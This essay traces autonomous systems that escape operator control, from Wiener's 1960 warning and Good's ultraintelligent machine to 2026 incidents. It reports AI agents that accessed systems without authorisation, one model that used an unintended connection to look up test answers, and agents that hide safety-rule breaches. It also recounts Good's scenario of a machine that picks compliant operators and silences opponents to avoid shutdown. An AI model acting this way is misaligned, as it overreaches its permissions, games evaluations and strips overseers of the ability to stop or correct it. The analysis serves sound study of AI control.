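# Autonomous computer systems that cause harm beyond their operators' control, and the early proposals for controlling them

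## What it means for a computer system to be beyond its operators' control

An autonomous system is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a program that trades shares on an exchange and an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task over many steps. Organisations use such systems because they act faster than people do and can work when nobody is watching. Computer scientists have argued since the 1950s that these same advantages allow a machine to do damage that its operators cannot stop in time or undo. Some later proposed controls, such as safety rules inside the software or legal limits on research.

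### Control and its loss

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, in 2025. In September 2026 the panel issued its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct ..." an autonomous AI system. The definition also fits the machines of the 1960s if "humans" is replaced with "operators" and "AI system" with "computer system". Because control must be reliable, operators whose stop command works on most days, but who can't tell beforehand which days, have lost control even on the days when it works. The definition sets no minimum duration, so an episode of twenty minutes counts.

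Other official definitions differ on that last point. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the UN wording. The definition in the International AI Safety Report is stricter, because it requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Most of the historical failures would not meet that definition, since somebody eventually regained control.

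*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature on AI, defence, aviation and nuclear power and found no settled definition of loss of control that officials could act on, partly because the phrase covers such a wide range of events. A chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, although it has little in common with a system that nobody can ever shut down. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposed three grades. "Deviation" is harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be.

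An operator is the person or organisation that runs a computer system and that others expect to be able to stop it. Using the term makes it clear that someone is responsible for the system. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had defined AI in its Preliminary Report of July 2026 without mentioning the people who develop and train the systems, and warned that policies would repeat the omission. His objection is to the definition of AI, but the word "humans" in the panel's later definition of loss of control is similarly vague, because it does not specify whose job it was to stop the machine. The author of a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, starts it, but the job of stopping it falls to the people who run the computers it reaches,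 who never agreed to run it.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) distinguishes semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, from fully autonomous ones, the most advanced of which write and run their own code beyond any limits set beforehand. It argues against building fully autonomous systems because such freedom could let them override human control. The distinction matters less for tracing harm than it may seem. A program that needs a signature only for payments above £10,000 is autonomous for smaller ones, and enough small payments can ruin a company.

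Hard-to-reverse harm is damage that remains after someone has stopped the system, or that takes far more to repair than it would have taken to prevent. Losing control of a system does not always cause such harm, since the system might only fill a disk. Operators can also do permanent damage with a system that follows their instructions exactly. According to the House of Lords Library, the effects of losing control of an AI system would depend on the system's powers and objectives, and experts disagree about whether and when a system that actively undermines human control will become a significant risk.

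### Malfunction, misuse and wrong instructions

In a malfunction, the system departs from its designers' specification because a part has failed or a programmer has made an error. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes an example at the Buncefield oil depot in England. A fuel tank's level sensor failed, so the operator never received the high-level alarm. An independent safety switch that should have shut off the incoming fuel automatically also failed. The tank overflowed and the depot exploded.

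Misuse needs no fault in the machine. Someone with a stolen password tells a payment program to send money abroad, and it does.

The remaining source of harm is a system that follows faulty instructions. For example, an operator might ask a program to free some disk space, and it might delete the only copy of the accounts because the operator didn't think to exclude them. Recent AI agents have also done this kind of thing. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to a test challenge it was supposed to solve. Such errors can also compound. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer, described to TechTarget how an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes the situation worse with further actions based on it.

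The International AI Safety Report sorts risks differently, into malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, it lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability. This unfortunately groups broken systems with badly instructed ones, which need different remedies. Engineers can find a malfunction by testing a system against its specification, but that test won't reveal an error in the specification itself.

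None of these sources of harm requires a machine to have a will of its own. A sensor can simply fail, and in a case of misuse the bad intention belongs to a person. Only for AI agents is it disputed whether the machine has goals of its own. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a commentary in Social Europe, defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. It argues that the OpenAI test agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had no agency, because they did it to complete tasks that people had assigned. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, however, warns that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody assigned, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it.

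How loss of control is defined may well affect the choice of countermeasure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates "adversarial" loss of control, in which a system works to undermine its operators, from "accidental" loss of control. It recommends automatic cut-outs for accidents and an escalating response against an adversary. But an operator whose records are filling with errors has to stop the process in either case.

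### Five tasks and a deadline

When a system goes wrong, its operators must notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and then repair the damage. Process engineers, who design chemical plants, have long used nearly the same list, which Akintoye and Harrow give as "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act".

Noticing a problem can take longer than any other step in responding to it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. According to TechTarget, one of these had gone undetected for months. Operators must also tell a real fault from a false alarm and find out which system is responsible. Deciding what to do is hard when a shutdown is expensive, or when nobody has settled in advance who may order one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI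 Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should trigger an emergency response.

Operators can act only if they have a means that works. The simplest is a kill switch, which designers build in so that someone can stop the system at once. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 would have financial firms keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate their models, including through a kill switch, the Hindustan Times reported. But operators may use a switch too late. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Recovery depends mostly on earlier work, such as keeping backups.

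The condition for control is that the first four tasks together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. Write *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* for the times that noticing, understanding, deciding and acting take, and *T* for the time from the start of the trouble to the point of no return. Operators keep control of the outcome if

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*.

The sum does not include restoring, but a good backup increases *T* by delaying the point at which damage becomes permanent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener based his 1960 warning on the left-hand side of this inequality, because people are slow and machines can be faster.

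Plant engineers call *T* the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, follows an international standard in defining it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the design limit by the rate at which the measured quantity is changing. One of their cases is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes from the alarm. Any time between the failure and the alarm would be added to those ten minutes, but nobody would know about the problem during that time.

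Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The two engineers simulated an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and a falling liquid level at the column's base. Operators had far less time in all three cases, and the engineers concluded that an alarm that relied on a person to respond was not an effective layer of protection in any of them. In such cases, an automatic device has to stop the process.

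In computer security, Winn Schwartau, who devised what he calls time-based security, writes the condition as *P* > *D* + *R*, meaning that a protection must hold for longer (*P*) than it takes to detect an attack (*D*) and respond to it (*R*). His example is a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. The window delays robbers so little that *P* is counted as zero, while detection and response take 121 seconds, and the robbers plan around those two minutes. The shop could reduce *R* by pressing for the police to arrive faster, or increase *P* by fitting stronger glass.

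Operators of computer systems can either shorten the time they need to respond or lengthen *T*, the time they have. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts a system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit, shortens the response. Nobody has to understand or decide anything during the emergency, but the system will sometimes halt unnecessarily. Operators can lengthen *T* by capping the speed at which the system may act or by confining it to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. For some actions *T* is practically zero. No response can undo a missile strike, for example, so the only useful control comes before the launch.

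### Two invented examples

Suppose a company runs a process that updates customer records at 1,000 changes a second, and one night it starts writing wrong values. The operators notice after ten minutes. They need five more to understand the fault and four to agree on a shutdown, which takes another minute. In those 20 minutes, the process makes 1.2 million changes. Only 60,000 of them happen during the shutdown, so a faster off switch would have prevented few of them.

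The damage depends on whether the company kept a log of the old values. If it did, a program can restore them, perhaps in another twenty minutes. If not, a clerk who takes 30 seconds to check and correct each record would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Even a complete log would not help recover parcels that have already gone to the wrong addresses.

Harm can grow much faster when a program copies itself. If a program starts as a single copy and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, there are 64 copies after one hour and 4,096 after two. Responding in one hour instead of two would therefore cut the damage to a sixty-fourth, whereas halving the response time in the records example would only have halved it. Deleting most of the copies also helps less, because the survivors keep doubling. If the operators delete 99 per cent of the 4,096 copies, about 41 survive, and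 in a little over an hour there are 4,096 again.

Suppose further that the operators can delete 100 copies a minute. The number of copies grows by about 7 per cent a minute, so at around 1,400 copies the program adds as many each minute as the operators can delete. Above that number, the operators fall further behind however long they work. If they don't intervene, the program reaches it after about an hour and three quarters, which is the value of *T* for operators who can delete copies at that rate. On a real network, growth would slow as the program ran out of computers to reach.

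### The nine cases

The cases below are in rough chronological order. Two are arguments made before the kind of machine they feared existed: Wiener's warning about learning machines, which the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disputed, and the statistician I. J. Good's account of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that would far surpass every human in all intellectual activities. Five concern systems that people built and ran: the computers of nuclear warning and missile defence, self-copying programs in the laboratory, the Internet worm of November 1988, automated trading, and OpenAI's test agents of 2026. The other two are proposals: Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 safety rules for software agents, and the calls since 2000 to halt or regulate research. The set is useful because it includes malfunction, misuse and wrong instructions, and because the time available to the operators varies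 widely. Original papers or official reports also survive for the older cases, so readers can check what people feared or observed against what they later said about it.

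## Wiener's warning about learning machines and Samuel's refutation, 1959–1960

On 27 December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He was known for his book on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief, which he thought most of the public held, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People found this belief comforting because it seemed to mean that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it was doing.

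Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. In September 1960 Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, defending the belief that Wiener had attacked.

### Speed and late criticism

Wiener began by conceding that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do its work, and he set no upper limit on this delay, which might last generations. This can happen with a machine that is faster than its operators but no more intelligent, and computers were already faster at a limited range of tasks. The operators can still criticise what the machine does, but their criticism comes after the task is complete and changes nothing. Wiener compared the operators to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

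In the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, the driver's problem is mostly *a*, the time it takes to act. Wiener was more worried about *u*, the time it takes to understand. A driver understands what a car is doing as it approaches a wall, so to illustrate his worry Wiener needed a machine that its own maker could not follow. The checkers program was the best example available.

### How the checkers program learned

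In his July 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel described work he had done in his spare time. He wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and demonstrated a learning program on television in February 1956.

No computer could play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three billion choices a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards from those positions to find its best move, assuming that the opponent would always pick the move that was worst for the program. This took about 30 seconds.

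The score was a weighted sum,

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*f*<sub>k</sub>,

in which each *f* measures some feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight that the program attaches to that feature. The program learned by changing the weights. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book that he finished in 1963, illustrated this with weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, which might change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose that one move leads to a position that rates 2, 0 and 1 on those features and another move leads to a position that rates 1, 2 and 2 (the ratings are invented). Under the old weights the positions score 22 and 25, so the program plays the second move. Under the new weights they score 22 and 20, and it plays the first.

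To find good weights, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. Alpha compared the score it had given a position with the score it calculated a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the later score was lower, it did the opposite. When Alpha won a game, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had failed to win about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to force it to try something different.

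The program also changed which features it used. Samuel supplied 38, of which 16 were active at any time. A feature that repeatedly proved a poor guide went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

In a first series of 28 games, the program replaced 29 features. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so that what had counted as an advantage now counted as a drawback. Samuel called the play in the first seven games extremely poor. By the end of the series the program was approaching the standard of a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic, partly because bad moves by its opponents misled it. He revised the procedure and ran a second series, in which the program learned more steadily. He concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or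 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours.

Wiener inferred that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That inference depends heavily on the word "completely". Samuel could stop the program whenever he liked, print its leading features and restore an earlier set of weights, so he still had control by any of the official definitions of loss of control. But he could no longer predict the program's moves or find the mistakes in them during a game. Wiener put it better a page later, and the checkers results support his claim there that this way of programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

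Wiener also overestimated how well Samuel's checkers program would play. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he thought that a little more study of the end game might bring it close to master level. In 1967, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay the masters.

### Missing information

An operator with a working off switch may still not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the brain receives no signals from them about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. Wiener considered this as disabling as paralysis. People control machines as they control their limbs, by acting, observing the result and correcting it. If a machine processes its incoming data faster than its operators can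 follow, they may find out too late that they should have switched it off.

Wiener's other illustration was the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The boy sees the flood but does not know the spell to end it, and Wiener remarked that he might have drowned while looking it up in his master's books. A way to stop the machine existed, but nobody had given it to the operator beforehand.

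Wiener then imagined a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory need not be fast by a computer's standards, and anyone could have walked in and counted the bottles. But the owner learns about the market slowly, and he has given the factory the wrong goal, since he wanted to sell bottles and programmed it only to make them.

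### The wrong purpose

In the bottle factory example, one man loses his business. Wiener was more afraid of the same mistake in a machine that decided when to fire nuclear weapons, and he thought it quite likely that somebody would use learning machines for that. A machine of this type needs a record of past games. Wiener compared it to Admiral Nelson, who took advantage of the inexperience that the continental navies had shown in earlier battles instead of planning for a perfect enemy. The checkers program could build up its record by playing all night, but nobody could collect a record of nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them.

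Designers would therefore have to train the machine on a war game. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points and sacrificed national survival. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener added that the rules of war games had always lagged behind the facts, and that people with an interest in nuclear weapons would tend to underrate the secondary damage when writing the rules.

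Wiener drew the general lesson from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He expected automation, and learning machines in particular, to carry out requests just as literally, without regard to what people meant.

Samuel's paper offers better evidence about computers than a horror story does, because its two examples come from a real program. Samuel had to tell the program that it was good to have more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed the sign of that term, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them.

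The other example is in a footnote. The program learned by adjusting its early scores to match its later ones. In principle, it could have matched them perfectly by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, but the scores would then have shown nothing about who was winning. Samuel prevented this by making the program always count the pieces. He could do so because he knew from ordinary checkers that pieces matter, and nobody has comparable knowledge of nuclear war.

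### What Wiener asked for

Wiener made two demands. The first was that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. The second was that before people start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they should make certain that they have given it the goal they actually want and not just "a colorful imitation" of it. The second demand is a fallback for when the first has failed. It applies only where the action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, so it would not have applied to Samuel's program, which he could stop between moves.

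Wiener proposed no test for either demand, and no law or institution to enforce them. The second is also harder to meet than it looks. He later explained that people usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with their expectations and turning back if necessary. A designer who shuts people out of that process has to foresee every step, which Wiener doubted people could do reliably. His analysis therefore suggests that operators can rarely be sure of the purpose and would do better not to build machines they cannot interrupt.

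In the book, Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over. He also discussed fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, for example by making a broken pump empty itself instead of exploding. He considered them useful against dangers that engineers already understand but of very little value against dangers that nobody has recognised.

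Wiener also suggested keeping a human critic inside the process. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose between them. A medical machine could pick out signs for a doctor to consider and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. He accepted that the critic would limit the machine's output, but thought a translator with the machine's help might still handle considerably more text than one without it. The arrangement doesn't help when a machine is used for its speed, as in share trading, because the work can't wait for an expert. Wiener also pointed out that there are no experts on nuclear war to act as critics.

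### Samuel's refutation and his later comments

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he wrote that a machine is no genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he said, are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

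Some contemporaries readily accepted the second option in Samuel's dilemma. Burck (1964) reported in the Fortune magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology held that people are no more or less determinate than computers, since their genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterwards. Samuel's dilemma has no force against someone who holds that view. Wiener did not need to hold it, because his arguments are about what operators know and when.

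Samuel remained confident, and in *Artificial Intelligence* Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his reasons more fully to Burck. The program now beat him consistently, but he did not think this made it superior to people, because a person could know every technique it used. It won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He expected that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He reasoned that people would have to understand more than they did then to show them, so human understanding would always stay ahead.

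Samuel's remark about speed supports Wiener's argument more than Samuel's own. If a person needs years to repeat the analysis behind a move, nobody can check the move during the game.

Samuel admitted one possible exception, an artificial brain as complex as a human one, which might act independently of people. He put the chance of building one at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Even then, he thought, people would control such a brain to the extent that they understood it. Wiener had asked for much the same thing in 1960, but he thought people would have to make sure that understanding came first, while Samuel expected that to happen as a matter of course.

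Wiener died in 1964. In March 1981 P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected papers, received draft comments from Samuel on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", an article Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) found this article level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 paper, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified, and that people who still shared them did science a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

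The charge of blaming the computer doesn't fit Wiener very well. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he is hardest on the people he called gadget worshippers, who hand a dangerous decision to a machine partly to escape responsibility for it. Samuel himself quoted a sentence from the older article in which Wiener attributed the dangers of machines to human "stupidities and shortcomings" and expressly not to independent will, and in 1981 Samuel thought this conclusion was still valid. On the question of will, Samuel was refuting a position that Wiener had rejected years before the dispute began.

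The twenty years of experience that Samuel appealed to are not a strong test of Wiener's warning either, because the warning concerned machines that take irrevocable actions faster than people can follow. By Samuel's own account, people had mainly used computers up to 1981 to store and process information, and the automatic factory had still not fully arrived. He also acknowledged that computers had advanced well beyond what Wiener expected in the 1950s, and supposed that Wiener would have been even more alarmed if he had foreseen this.

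### Whether anything comes out that nobody put in

Samuel's principle can be read as a claim about causes or about knowledge. As a claim about causes, it is nearly right. If the checkers program starts with the same weights and meets the same moves, it will play the same game. But its opponents' moves are also causes, and Samuel did not write those. When weak opponents misled the program, they influenced it in a way Samuel would have preferred to prevent. Wiener observed that a learning machine gets part of its playing personality from its opponents.

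The principle fails as a claim about knowledge on Samuel's own evidence. He wrote in the abstract of his 1959 paper that the correct signs and weights of the features were "unknown and unspecified" when the program began to learn. He therefore could not have put the correct weights into the program, only a procedure for finding them. Writing that procedure did not give him knowledge of the weights, even if they were implicit in it, just as a mathematician who writes down a set of axioms does not then know all the theorems implicit in them.

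Wiener answered that Samuel would have had no difficulty beating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits. The lost games are not decisive evidence that he failed to foresee them, because a program that never learned anything might also beat its author by looking further ahead than he could. The program's changing weights are better evidence. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and had been able to win again after some instruction and practice. If Burck's account is also correct, the program had overtaken him again by 1964.

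Samuel's clause about subsidiary intentions covers the learned weights, since the program derived them by his rules. This keeps his principle true, but operators need to know what a machine will do before it does it. Learning afterwards that the result followed from their own instructions is of little help to them.

Samuel's case is stronger on the limits of what his program could learn. The program adjusted weights for features on a list he had written, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. Because it could make only legal moves, he could be sure, without predicting its moves, that it would only play checkers, whatever weights it arrived at. A programmer can therefore restrict what a program is able to do even without being able to foresee what it will learn.

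### Which of Wiener's steps need a machine with a will

Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, that would not affect Wiener's arguments from speed and missing information. The car that hits the wall has no will, and the owner of the bottle factory is ruined because he gets information too late, not because the machinery rebels.

The argument from wrong purpose becomes stronger if a machine has only the intentions its programmer specified, because nothing in the machine can then correct a bad specification. A program that scores the loss of a piece as a gain will keep losing pieces, whereas a foreman told to make as many bottles as possible would probably report at some point that the warehouse was full.

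Samuel's checkers program does weaken one part of Wiener's article. Wiener argued that people want their machines, like slaves, to be both intelligent and subservient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. As machines improved, he thought, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that they might come to rule mankind would come closer to being true. But a slave's intelligence threatens his master because the slave has interests of his own, whereas the checkers program became a better player than Samuel and remained just as obedient. Wiener could answer that a master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning ends up doing whatever the slave advises. That danger is real, but it comes from the master's lack of information and does not support Butler's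 prediction.

The remaining dispute is whether people understand a machine before it acts or only afterwards. Samuel must have understood his learning procedure to write it, but he found out which weights it would settle on only by watching the results. Even his understanding of the procedure was sometimes wrong. In his second series of games, a programming error disabled the step by which Beta took over Alpha's weights, and it stayed disabled for part of the tests. The computer carried out the program as written, and Samuel had introduced the error without knowing it. Because the program was only playing checkers, the error did no more harm than preventing a strict comparison between his two sets of results.

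## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the limits of the power switch, 1951–1970

Samuel could stop his checkers program by turning off the computer. Eight years before Samuel's 1959 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing had considered the same remedy for machines that might think better than people do. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another talk from about the same time, he said that he expected machine thinking, once started, to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and that people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

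Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the publisher's blog, reads both remarks as satire on the newspapers of the time, which were predicting that the controlled monster would become "the monster in control". The post also points out that he called the prospect "remote". Turing was joking, and he cited Samuel Butler's comic novel *Erewhon*, but the talk also makes a serious point. His whole phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the prospect could certainly give people anxiety. He compared the danger with that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because people have lived beside them for so long, and then said that the danger from machines was much closer.

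Turing assumed that the switch would work and did not say who would recognise a strategic moment to use it, or how. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, criticised the proposal on this point in 1970, after a decade of papers on how a machine might become clever enough for the question to matter.

### Good's first versions, 1959 and 1962

Good described the process in an IBM research report of June 1959, a month before Samuel's checkers paper came out. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes the main passage. Good wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination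 of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explained how engineers might get that far. He started from a cliché he had often heard at conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to, except when it goes wrong. Samuel had based his reply to Wiener on almost the same principle. Good thought the cliché was becoming less convincing, because programs were now proving elementary theorems, sometimes more elegantly than their programmers would have.

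Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for slightly more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

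Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He treated selfishness as an obstacle to progress and did not mention that a machine with a reason to avoid replacement would have much the same reason to avoid being switched off.

Good was equally optimistic about control. He thought there should eventually be only one of these oracles, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he suggested, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. But neither government authorises the merger in his scenario, so both have lost control of their machines by the definition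 that the UN's scientific panel now uses.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Good 1964*, he completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. Some scholars date its publication to 1965 and others to 1966. In the opening sentence, Good declares that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was certainly not urging restraint.

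Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has the following steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
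4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. There will therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which will leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the definition and the second step. Good did not argue separately for the fourth step and wrote only that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His optimism depends on that proviso, which later writers have sometimes dropped. Chalmers (2010), for example, leaves it out when quoting the passage in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument. The operators of an ultraintelligent machine would probably not understand it well enough to work out how to control it, so they would have to ask it. A docile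 machine would answer truthfully, but its operators would already have most of the control they were asking for. If the machine were not docile, its answer may be worthless, and the operators would have difficulty noticing. Wiener had wanted people to understand a machine before they relied on it, whereas Good expected them to get that understanding from the machine afterwards.

Chalmers restated the argument to show what an opponent has to deny. His premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person within centuries, AI more intelligent than the cleverest person within decades of that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. All three hold only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples would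 be a nuclear war, a successful ban on the research, or a machine like the selfish one in Good's 1962 essay, if it declined to design a successor. Chalmers also assumed, for simplicity, that intelligence is one quantity that can be compared between systems.

The fourth step has attracted the most careful criticism. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepted for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputed how fast their intelligence would then grow. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence increases a thousandfold in under 18 months. Few things grow like that for long. A famous 1960 model, for example, extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the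 population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies obtained more than forty US regulatory approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity at a regular pace between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, and they made up the difference with huge increases in staff and money.

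These figures are good evidence that an explosion is not "unquestionable". They are weaker evidence that it won't happen, because in each case the problems became harder while the researchers stayed about as clever as before, and Good's claim was about researchers who also become cleverer. He had no data on which effect would be stronger. In a note to the 1962 essay he had raised a related doubt, that a brain above a certain size might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as some businesses do.

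People can find it hard to switch off any machine whose advice they have come to rely on, whether or not that machine ever designs a better one.

### Who holds the switch

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and repeated Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. Some people had already suggested that operators should stand ready to cut off the machine's power, but Good replied that it was not so simple.

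In the passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine first recommends who should operate it and that they be paid well. It selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, if possible, just as they should with politicians.

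The switch works throughout this story, and an engineer who tested it every morning would find no fault. In the inequality *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, the time to act, *a*, is still about a second. But the time to decide, *d*, grows without limit because nobody who can reach the switch wants to use it.

The last steps are the least convincing, since a machine can have people imprisoned only if a government has already given it command of the police. Getting friendly operators appointed requires much less, and can happen without a plan. If a company lets a program advise on recruitment, and people who distrust the program tend to leave, the control room will gradually fill with people who trust it.

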